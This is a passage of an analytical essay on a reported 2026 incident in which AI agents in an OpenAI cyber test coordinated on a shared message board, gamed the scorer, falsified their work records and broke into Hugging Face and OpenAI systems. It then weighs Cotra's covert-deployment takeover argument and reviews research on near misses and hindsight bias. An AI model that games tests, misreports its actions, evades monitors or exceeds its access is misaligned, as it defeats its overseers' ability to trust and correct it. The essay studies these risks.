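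OpenAI offers its own upward counterfactual. It says the monitor it now runs, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the team might not have acted on the alert. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents that were using the service as a message board, and decided there was no need to stop them.

### Why the agents attacked

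In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Other writers repeated this. For example, Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* described a successful theft of the answer key.

The August investigation found that the agents already had the answers two days before anyone broke into Hugging Face. Within an hour of the message board's creation, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. Within about four hours, another agent, whose task was solvable, had confirmed that the method worked.

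The agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Instead of simply submitting these flags, they started several large projects to deceive the scorer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night.

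The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
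| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30. The July account was therefore incomplete but not baseless. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also point out that the two motives are hard to separate, because another agent's records might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

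The two August reports don't fully agree on the agents' motive. OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, although it also says they tried to trick the scorer. The outside investigation is more convincing on motive because the investigators traced individual messages to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning behind them.

### Worse versions built on the July account

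The July account suggested that the attack had a natural end, since an attacker seeking the answers to a test would probably stop once it had them. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the AI got everything it wanted and went back to its exam. Pueyo drew a much darker lesson in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, but also wrote that the AI achieved its goal on 13 July.

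In fact, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Nobody knows whether the agents would have learned enough about the scorer to be satisfied.

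This makes one worse version of events more credible, in which the only change is that the unexplained shutdown comes later and the agents keep running for a few more days. How likely a later shutdown was depends on what caused the shutdown. A time limit set by OpenAI would have stopped the runs at the same point in nearly every version of events, but if a computer happened to crash, Hugging Face was lucky that it crashed when it did. The attack might also have faded by itself, since the agents were learning little about the scorer and one of the most influential had apparently stopped taking part.

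The agents already had the answers when they attacked, so other counterfactuals from July no longer work. In one, Hugging Face prevents the attack by not storing any answers. In another, the agents fail to find answers there and might search one company after another. A credible counterfactual in which they go on to other companies now has to start with places that might hold information about the scorer.

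The new account also changes which fixes look promising. In July a critic named David Spies argued that the test was unfair because it did not tell agents which solution the designers wanted. Alexander took this to mean that hacking the answer key was the only way to get a good score. Clearer instructions might help an agent with a solvable task but would not help one with an impossible task, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model has solved.

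If OpenAI had instead told the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag, many would probably have submitted their false solutions and finished. Hugging Face would not have been attacked, but OpenAI might have recorded excellent scores and learned nothing about what its agents would do to get them.

Cotra proposes a more worrying change, in which the agents had read that people would check their work. She thinks they might then have put the same effort into deceiving people. Some organisations, including METR, do have people read the records of their tests to look for cheating. The agents were already trying to falsify their own records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. These were small, obvious experiments, but a more determined effort could have made the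 incident much harder to reconstruct.

This is a better counterfactual than most of those from July because it changes only a small thing, what the agents read about the test, and their projects do seem to have followed from what they read. The change could also have the opposite effect, because an agent that expects people to read its records may decide not to cheat at all.

### Cotra's argument

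Soon after the investigation appeared, Cotra gave her view of where such incidents could lead. She was not speaking for METR or the other investigators.

She starts from how quickly agents' conduct has worsened. Six months earlier, a typical documented case of cheating involved one agent working for perhaps a few minutes to alter the tests its code had to pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from Digital Spirits, argues that little about the hack was new, but it describes the hack as one secret model working with GPT-5.6 Sol, not hundreds of agents that organised themselves.

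Some of the change, however, reflects a larger experiment rather than worse conduct. OpenAI ran a very large number of agents at once, gave some of them budgets that lasted for days, and let them share a service. It found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The comparison also relies on the worst cases that became public at two different times, which is a poor way to measure a trend.

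The agents' cooperation was impressive but uneven. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) worries that AI systems coordinate better than humans and points to the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves. But many of the agents that volunteered expected to fail anyway, because they had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have. The agent that invented one of the riskiest experiments withdrew from its own trial to protect its score. Another announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

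Cotra argues that another jump of this kind could lead agents to try hard to maintain a covert deployment, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. The agents in July already sought resources that would be useful for almost anything, such as credentials and better internet access. Their budgets constantly limited them, and she told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would probably have started more agents if they had found an easy way to do it.

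This is a reasonable inference about agents that want to finish a task, but wanting to pass a test is different from wanting to continue after it ends. The best evidence for a more lasting motive is that some agents passed on their notes before their runs ended so that others could continue the work. But the agents barely thought about humans and seldom tried to hide from them. Cotra calls this perhaps the most important mitigating factor, but doubts it will last because the same models understand people well when they work as chatbots.

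Cotra next claims that agents will probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Her forecast covers only this step, not a takeover. The intrusion of 19 July supports it, since agents gained broad control of a group of OpenAI's computers. But maintaining a covert deployment is harder than setting one up, and METR judged in its survey of incidents that agents were still far from able to maintain one against determined opposition. Cotra also says the difficulty depends on each company's security, which she cannot fully assess.

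Once established, a covert deployment could persist and grow. Its members might recruit newer and more capable models, disable the systems meant to detect them, or tamper with the data used to train their successors. The recruitment has a partial precedent. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access, so a newer model built on the work of an older one without anyone planning it. However, these were abandoned files rather than a functioning deployment, and OpenAI ended the intrusion the same day.

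The last part of the argument is a forecast about how widely people will use AI and how much control they will give up. Cotra expects AI companies to hand over more and more of their research to AI, and governments and armies to come to depend on it. Agents that secretly controlled a leading AI company might then be able to seize power. The events of July are not evidence for or against this forecast.

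### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was describing her impression of how far agents had moved, though the figure could easily be mistaken for a probability estimate.

Suppose a burglar walks two miles to a bank and stops outside its locked door. He has covered more than 99% of the distance to the vault, but his chance of opening it may be close to zero. His chance depends on the door, the guards and the vault, not on how far he has walked.

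The table gives two sets of invented probabilities for the remaining steps in Cotra's argument. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Remaining step | Weak detection | Strong detection |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to set up a covert deployment | 70% | 70% |
| They succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Nobody finds it before newer models join | 60% | 10% |
| It gains control of the company | 60% | 60% |
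| It uses that control to seize power | 70% | 70% |
| All five | 14% | 2.4% |

With weak detection, each of the five steps is more likely than not to happen, but the probability that all five happen is only 14%. With strong detection it is 2.4%, even though the agents have come just as far along the path. A listener who hears that they are "more than 50% of the way" cannot tell from that which probability is closer to the truth.

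Multiplying the probabilities can also make people too complacent. If agents got 20 independent chances to avoid detection at 10% each, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. Replacing 10% with 88% in the table raises the total to 21%. AI companies run many agents, so counting only one attempt may be wrong. However, the chances would not be independent, since a company that catches one covert deployment would presumably look for others. There may also be routes to a takeover that do not require these five steps.

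Cotra bases her impression of distance on the number of agents involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived, but she has no rule for combining these into one figure. Nothing in the argument establishes that the remaining steps are as easy as the earlier ones either, and Cotra does not say that they are. Readers may still infer from the image of distance that if agents covered half of it in six months, they will cover the other half in the next six.

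A takeover is not a credible worse version of what happened in July. It would have required governments and armies to depend on these systems far more than they did, and agents to have aims that nobody has observed. Changing so much at once turns the counterfactual into a forecast, as does imagining the GPT-2 bug in a much stronger system. The incident is better described as a possible precursor, because it included some early steps on a path that people had worried about. Nobody has yet seen this path through to its end, as nuclear engineers have with real accidents.

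### The milder readings

Many people have pointed out that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the test. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and the agents lacked the instructions it gives its public products. In early experiments, OpenAI found that restoring the usual instructions and tools could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary customers' agents behave.

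It is much less reassuring about Cotra's path, which begins with the models that companies run internally. Companies will keep reducing safeguards in some tests because they need to know what their models can do. Beth Barnes of METR gave OpenAI credit for this, since it could have avoided the risk by not running such tests. The 100-fold reduction is also hard to apply to a group. If only 12 agents had been on the message board instead of 1,200, they might have achieved nothing, or one might have found the same way into Hugging Face.

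Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research sensibly warned in July against concluding that current alignment methods do not work, because OpenAI might not have used them on some of the models. The August investigation only partly settled whether it had. OpenAI had not built the research model to obey every request or to demonstrate bad behaviour, but it removed some details of the model's training from the published report. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, so the problem was not confined to an experimental model.

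Poor containment is another explanation. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a service, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found an intruder's account on that service. It has since removed the service from the test environment, added separate layers of network controls and expanded its monitoring. If these measures work, a path to catastrophe that looked short in July could become much harder to follow. A defender of Cotra's view can reply that OpenAI also made repairs on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The later repairs are far more extensive, but only further tests will show whether they are good enough.

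Perhaps the most natural reading is that the agents only wanted a good score. This fits nearly everything they did, including solving a task while they controlled OpenAI's computers. If so, the incident reveals a limited amount about their aims, but it does show that they were willing to break into a company for information that they turned out not to need. An agent with a narrow goal can still do great damage if almost anything might help it succeed, although it also has a reason to stop when its test is over.

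Finally, nobody has observed the later steps. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how limited the harm was. Alexander replied that the first sign of a danger is often mild, as when a patient with cancer notices only a cough. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mild harm in July proves that later harm will be mild. But doctors know how cancer develops because they have followed many patients, and there is no such record for groups of AI agents. Alexander's other evidence, that AI systems keep improving, suggests they will get better at hacking. It is much weaker evidence that they will try to stay hidden or that people will fail to notice.

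### What the investigators could not examine

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the best public evidence about the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI agreed to only seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they collaborated and whether the test contributed. The agreement also set the investigation's period, from 26 June to 13 July.

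It excluded several questions that matter for this dispute:

- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which METR's general proposal for such investigations includes;
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of incidents;
- how training had produced it, and what might correct it;
- how far the intrusion had spread and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
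- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The chosen dates also left out the intrusion of 19 July, the event most relevant to a covert deployment. Almost everything the public knows about that intrusion comes from OpenAI. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the attack on Hugging Face is the only reason anyone knows about the failures inside OpenAI. OpenAI's own staff would have known something, since its internal systems alerted them on 19 July. But without an outside victim, OpenAI might never have published its findings or invited investigators in.

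OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in places they mark in the text. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

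On their first visit, the investigators had records from only about 30% of the agents on the message board and could not form a clear picture. They learned most of the story on the third visit, from a much larger set of records. No human could read them all in the time available, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they admit they might not have noticed if it had.

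These limits affect the hypothetical worse versions of the attack more than the basic facts. The messages, the stolen credentials and the dates are well documented. Reruns like those AISI carried out on Claude Mythos 5 could test what the agents would have done with more time, or if they had expected people to check their work. Nobody has been able to do this with the research model, because OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. Cotra thinks this was a mistake and that researchers should be able to study the model under tighter security. OpenAI still has copies in restricted storage, so it could allow those tests.

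## Why a near miss can reassure people instead of warning them

People can agree on the facts of a near miss and draw opposite lessons from it. After the attack on Hugging Face, Tyler Cowen felt partly reassured, while Pueyo called it a dress rehearsal for human extinction. Psychologists have studied both reactions in experiments about spacecraft, hurricanes, investments and exams. People seem to be reassured more often than alarmed, though alarm isn't always more accurate.

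### Judging a decision by its result

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) report the best-known experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants' ratings of the manager were similar after a success and a near miss, but clearly different after a failure.

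The researchers later described the story in Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen's magazine article *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. Under time pressure, the manager skips a review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In the successful version, nothing goes wrong. In the near miss, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the spacecraft can still send back data because of where the sun happens to be. In the failure, the sun is in the wrong place and the spacecraft is lost.

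The manager took the same gamble in all three versions, so someone judging only his decisions should rate him equally in each. Someone who also considers what the launch revealed should rate him lower after the near miss than after the success, because the near miss proves that the flaw he ignored was real. The participants, both students and people who worked for NASA, did neither and excused him because the mission had worked. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

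Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. In one experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover when that might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

People felt safer after learning of a near miss, but they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Dillon and Tinsley therefore concluded that the results were not fully explained by people sensibly revising the odds. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk people calculate, and suggest that decisions depend mostly on felt risk.

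Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same pattern with hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. People who had information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In another study, the researchers varied the stated probability that a hurricane would cause damage and asked people whether they would evacuate. Near-miss information still strongly affected their answers.

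### When it is reasonable to feel safer

The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) points out that a near miss can be good evidence of safety. Suppose a factory's workers have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times, but the tank has never exploded. If they had no idea beforehand how often such events end in an explosion, they have learned that it is rare. A safety engineer who already knows the ratio of near misses to explosions learns from another near miss only that the dangerous situation has come up again. The workers can therefore reasonably find a near-miss report reassuring while the engineer reasonably takes it as a warning.

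A simple formula shows how much the workers should learn. If they start by treating every possible ratio as equally likely, then after *n* similar near misses without an accident, they should estimate the chance that the next one ends in an accident as:

1 / (*n* + 2)

The formula gives 33% after one near miss, 8% after ten and 1% after a hundred. It assumes that the near misses are independent and that conditions stay the same. The second assumption fits AI companies poorly because they replace their models every few months.

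But the danger also depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official at AISI had believed before July 2026 that agents would act against outsiders in 1% of test runs, and that 10% of those runs would harm someone. She would have expected harm in 0.1% of all runs. In fact, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, and investigators found no resulting harm. She might reasonably halve her estimate of how often such action causes harm, from 10% to 5%. But if she also raises her estimate of how often it happens to 8%, the overall risk becomes 0.4%, four times her original estimate.

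She would be right to have more confidence in whatever stopped the agents, but still wrong to feel safer overall. People can easily miss the second point because "it has happened ten times and nobody was hurt" sounds like a single piece of good news.

Sandman's argument doesn't justify the reaction of the participants in the hurricane experiment, who had been told the probability of damage. They were in the safety engineer's position but behaved more like the factory workers. Dillon's summary of the research in *Close encounters* suggests that a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster to be, not how likely they think it is. That could also be sensible if they had learned something about their own homes, such as that the roof can withstand a strong wind. But it makes no sense if the hurricane simply weakened before it arrived.

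### "It held" and "it almost happened"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and are less likely to protect themselves. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this. They found this pattern in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

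If a hurricane passes over a house without damaging it, the owner may conclude that the house is strong. Researchers call this a resilient near miss. If she also learns that a falling tree missed her bedroom by a metre, she may conclude that she was lucky, which makes it a vulnerable near miss. Dillon argues that almost every near miss can be read either way, so officials who give the public only the costs and probabilities of a disaster shouldn't expect everyone to respond the same way.

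This effect comes only partly from wording. A description that highlights vulnerability usually adds a fact, such as the falling tree, and that fact may be a good reason to worry. An incident report that leaves out how the harm almost came about makes readers feel safer than they should.

Stressing vulnerability may also achieve less than it seems to. According to Sandman, people who learn of a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who learn of no near miss. Tinsley and colleagues claim that such information encourages precautions, which is compatible with Sandman's view because people do take more precautions than after a resilient near miss. But if Sandman is right, a safety officer who publicises a near miss can usually hope only to avoid making her colleagues less careful.

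In three later studies, business students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after subtle prompts about accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk. The prompts didn't require a more dramatic description of the near miss.

Evidence from real storms is more mixed. In July 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the area later that year. Dillon recounts that two geographers, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, looked for people who had stopped trusting warnings after the first evacuation, and found that the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave for Fran. In 2019, researchers surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as Hurricane Dorian approached, and surveyed 255 of the same households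 again after it missed the state. People were less worried about flooding afterwards, but that is to be expected once a hurricane has gone, and it doesn't show that they would prepare less for the next one.

### Dwelling on the worse outcome

The experiments on near misses examine how people interpret an event when they hear about it. An analyst who uses downward counterfactuals also deliberately imagines a worse outcome. Earlier research suggested that imagining a worse outcome mainly makes people feel better, as with the blackjack players who were told they had won. McMullen and Markman (2000), in *Downward Counterfactuals and Motivation*, found that it can also alarm people, depending on where they direct their attention.

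Their first experiment asked 58 students to imagine they had $10,000 in an investment. If its price fell below 30, they would lose half the money, and if it rose above 60, they would double it. The students saw 30 days of prices, which began at 40 and ended at 45. At one point the price dropped to 32, but it never went above 48, so all the students saw a near miss for a loss but not for a gain.

The researchers then gave the students different advice, supposedly from a financial adviser. They told one group to focus on what could have happened, another to focus on what they had and compare it with what could have happened, and a control group to think only about the end result. A second experiment repeated this with 45 students and also measured their feelings.

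| Advice | Left the investment, first experiment | Average withdrawal | Left the investment, second experiment | Average withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on what could have happened | 63% | $7,395 | 87% | $8,400 |
| Think only about the end result | 32% | $4,955 | 60% | $5,667 |
| Compare what you have with what could have happened | 6% | $2,112 | 27% | $2,964 |

McMullen and Markman call the alarming effect the "wake-up call" and the comforting one the "Pangloss effect", after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. In the second experiment, students who felt more fear, worry and regret withdrew more money, even after the researchers accounted for the advice they had received. Feeling relieved or fortunate did not predict their decisions.

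This is a cleaner test of attention than the hurricane studies, because everyone saw the same prices. But the experiments were small, the money was imaginary, and the advice nearly told the students how to think. In the second experiment, the difference between the most alarmed group and the control group was too small to rule out chance, at least for the decision to leave.

It is also unclear whether the alarmed students made better decisions. The price ended at 45, halfway between 30 and 60. If it was as likely to rise as to fall, the students were as likely to gain $10,000 as to lose $5,000. A cautious investor might still have withdrawn, but staying would have made money on average. Imagining the loss made students act, but it probably led many of them to give up a good bet.

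A third experiment used something the students cared about, their first exam grade in a course. The researchers divided 53 students into three groups. One group vividly imagined receiving a worse grade, another imagined a worse grade and compared it with their real one, and a control group imagined no other grade. The first group felt worse than the control group and was more motivated to work, with an average motivation score of 3.9 compared with 3.2. The group that compared grades scored 2.8, which was not reliably different from the control group. The experiment measured only what students intended to do. To avoid affecting anyone's real studying, the researchers ended by having every student imagine a high grade on the next exam and list ways to improve.

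This suggests that analysts who say an AI incident "could have been much worse" may be more motivated to fix the problem if they then go through the worse version in detail, including who would have been hurt and how. If they mention the worse version only to observe that things turned out better, they may feel that nothing needs fixing.

### Alarm does not provide a solution

Even an alarmed person needs to know what to do. In 1994, the psychologist Neal Roese published three experiments comparing upward and downward counterfactuals. In one, students recalled a disappointing exam. Those who imagined how it could have gone better intended more strongly to do things that would help them next time. In another, people solved anagrams on a computer. They improved more after imagining a better result than a worse one, and more after imagining an action they could have added than one they could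 have left out.

Roese's explanation is that an upward counterfactual often contains a plan. A student who thinks "if I had studied harder, I would have got a better grade" knows what to do next, while one who thinks "I could have failed" may not. McMullen and Markman accept this but reply that sometimes the solution is obvious. A driver who almost crashes while talking on the phone doesn't need an upward counterfactual to know that she should put the phone down.

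If agents reach the internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated, the developer should obviously stop the test. It is much less obvious how to change a model that attacks people after being told that they are real. A worse version of an incident gives people a reason to act, but a better version, called an upward counterfactual, can suggest what to do. The reruns of AISI's incident also tested upward counterfactuals, and an explicit prohibition worked far better than information about the maintainer.

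### Why closeness is a poor guide to probability

People often judge how likely a disaster was by how close it felt. The Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* gives an everyday example, in which the writer scratches off a lottery card, finds only one letter missing and thinks "I almost won that time!" But the card was certain to lose from the moment it was printed, and its missing letter doesn't make the next card more likely to win.

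*Propensities and Counterfactuals*, a paper by Kahneman and Varey first published in 1990, distinguishes between two kinds of probability that people confuse in such cases. A disposition is how likely an outcome was before the episode began. A propensity is how likely it seemed from the way events were unfolding. A footballer who rarely misses a penalty has a strong disposition to score. A shot by a player who usually misses still had a strong propensity to go in if it was heading into the corner of the goal before it hit the post. People say that something "almost happened" when it looked as though it was about to.

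A near miss can be useful evidence if the signs of progress are real. Suppose an agent tries to guess a six-digit access code and gets five of the digits right. If the system reports which digits are correct, the agent needs at most nine more guesses. If the system only rejects the whole code, the agent has learned only that one of a million possible codes is wrong. An investigator might be equally alarmed by both logs, but the agent made progress only in the first case.

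Experiments suggest that the feeling that a disaster was close can badly distort people's estimates of risk, an effect psychologists call the proximity heuristic. Participants exaggerated the probability of death when a disaster seemed close, and sometimes thought death was more likely after a near accident than after a real one. They also considered near accidents at least as good as real ones for predicting future disasters, even though near accidents are more common and less serious.

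In these results, near accidents made people overestimate the danger, whereas Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses reassured people. The results probably differ because people focus on different parts of the event. They judge the danger by how close someone came to dying if the story draws attention to that, but treat the event as a success if it draws attention to the good outcome. Both groups judge by an easily noticed detail instead of the probability, so correcting one mistake can easily cause the other.

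Some dangerous events don't feel like near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen distinguish narrow escapes, such as a firefighter leaving a building just before it collapses, from the small failures that businesses experience every day and hardly notice. The nuclear plant whose backup generators were both unavailable for five days is an example of the second kind, because nobody there felt they had narrowly escaped anything.

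The choice of words can help a little. In four experiments with 1,228 people, published in 2024, psychologists asked people whether an outcome "almost happened" or "easily could have happened". Judgments of "almost" depended mostly on whether the outcome had been possible at all, and less on further increases in its probability. For "easily could have", people treated the step from impossible to possible like any other change in probability. An investigator who wants to convey that an outcome was likely should therefore prefer "this could easily have happened", ideally with an estimate of its probability.

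### How people describe AI incidents

Reports on AI incidents often mention that no harm resulted or that a human caught the problem. The second phrase may be just as reassuring as the first, although it sounds more like a warning because it implies that there was something to catch. Sandman describes a resilient near miss as one in which people did a good job of preventing the accident, and "a human caught it" suggests that they did. The table compares four ways of describing the attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's test.

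| Description | What readers may conclude | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "No harm resulted." | The danger was small. | What stopped the agent, and whether it would work again |
| "A human caught it." | Human oversight works. | The human was an outsider whom the agent was trying to deceive, and nobody at AISI was watching the agent |
| "An agent almost planted malware in public software." | Thousands of people were nearly victims. | The project seems to have had very few users, and nobody knows how close the maintainer came to approving the code |
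| "An outsider refused malicious code that could have infected a few computers." | The test depended on someone who had not agreed to take part, but the likely harm was limited. | How often other maintainers would refuse |

The last of the four descriptions is the best because it identifies both the barrier and the potential severity. It is not especially reassuring or frightening, which suits an event where the margin is uncertain and the credible harm was small. The GPT-2 bug was never close to a catastrophe, so a description designed to make readers feel vulnerable would mislead them.

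These are inferences from research on other subjects, and the closest comparison is a reason for some caution about them. In *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*, Rosoff, John and Cui (2017) gave 773 people a story about a nuclear plant that loses coolant. Versions of the story differed in what caused the problem, whether there might be a radiation leak later, and whether a fail-safe design, an expert or a coincidence had stopped the accident. People were more upset, saw more risk and were more inclined to avoid the danger when the cause was external, such as an earthquake, than when it was internal, such as a software failure. Uncertainty about a later leak had the same effect. The summary of the results mentions no effect of what had stopped the accident, which is a reason to doubt that people would react very differently to "a human caught it" and "it was luck".

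AISI's incident leaves an uncertainty similar to the one about a later leak. AISI found no evidence that the agent had reached anything outside the container where its code ran. A reader might take this as proof that it reached nothing, or might worry about what investigators had missed. The report would be more useful if it explained what they checked and what traces such an intrusion would have left.

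Reactions to the incidents of 2026 illustrate these patterns but can't test them. Cowen and Pueyo drew opposite lessons from the same attack, and Willison was unsurprised by an incident that AISI considered close. But these people probably had different views about AI before July, and those views may explain their reactions better than anything they read about the incidents.

The developers' behaviour is a more troubling example. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after they discovered its agents' message board, and AISI was slow to reconsider risks it had accepted with earlier models. Dillon and Tinsley's findings suggest that people whose earlier tests had ended well would make such decisions, but time pressure or a failure to understand what the agents were doing could also explain them.

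The public may also be alarmed by some events and ignore others for reasons that have little to do with the danger. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the objective size of a nuclear accident does not explain most of the attention it received, and that chance and media coverage may matter more. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry is much less famous than Three Mile Island, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the fire had a 40% chance of damaging the core. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the core at Three Mile Island was damaged.

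Sandman notes that people still disagree about how to classify Three Mile Island. Much of the public saw it as a serious accident. The nuclear industry saw it as a false alarm, since very little radiation escaped and nobody died, and took it as proof that nuclear power is safe. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss. People could end up describing the attack on Hugging Face in the same three ways.

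## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the inflation of imagined risks

The objection that downward counterfactuals encourage hindsight bias mixes up several errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable or likely than it seemed beforehand. An analyst might conclude that an event was bound to end as it did, blame the people involved for not seeing it coming, or imagine a catastrophe for so long that it starts to seem likely. The last error isn't hindsight bias, because the catastrophe never happened, and it needs different remedies.

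Blank and colleagues proposed dividing hindsight bias into three parts (cited in Wann, 2008): people overestimate how predictable an outcome was, think it had to happen, and misremember what they used to believe.

### What hindsight does to a near miss

*Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975; reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each passage had four possible endings. Some students read only the passage, while others were also told that one of the endings was true, which was false in most cases. All of the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the information in the passage.

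Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an ending had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who read no ending, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not read the ending, or to guess what students who had not read it would say. The average rise was only slightly smaller, at 9.2 and 8.7 points.

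A near miss is known to have ended without a catastrophe, so hindsight should make the harmless ending look more likely than it was, and a catastrophe less likely. Fischhoff's students gave lower probabilities to endings they believed had not occurred. Learning of a British victory lowered the average probability they gave to a stalemate without a peace settlement from 32% to 15%. Students who read an ending also judged 11.5% of the other endings impossible, compared with 8.0% among students who read no ending.

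Memory is biased in the same direction. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were during the trips. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. If an event had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they actually had. A safety engineer who gave a test a 10% chance of going badly wrong may likewise remember saying 5% after it ends harmlessly.

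On average, reading that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. Suppose an analyst who didn't know how an incident ended would give catastrophe a 10% chance, so that the odds of a harmless ending are nine to one. If learning that the ending was harmless doubles those odds to 18 to one, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls to about 5%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because the effect was weaker for endings that the students already thought likely. With the smallest increase in the experiment, a factor of 1.2, her estimate would fall only to 8.5%. Both figures are illustrations, since no ending in the experiment seemed close to 90% likely beforehand.

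Attempts to replicate the research have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and preregistered the study, committing to a method and analysis in advance. They found no significant difference, and the effect across all comparisons pooled was only 0.12. A 2024 attempt by Pinto also failed. Hindsight bias may therefore be much weaker than its reputation suggests, at least for brief accounts of events that don't matter to the reader, so an investigator should not assume that knowing the ending has halved her estimate.

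If hindsight affects how people see near misses, that is a reason to use downward counterfactuals. Imagining a worse ending raises the estimated probability of catastrophe again, though it may raise it too far, which is a separate problem. Woo makes a related argument in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, blaming outcome bias for the neglect of moderate earthquakes in the Indian Ocean before the 2004 tsunami.

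### Excusing and blaming the people involved

Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems, while outcome bias changes how good a decision seems, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988) separated the two in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people the probabilities. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

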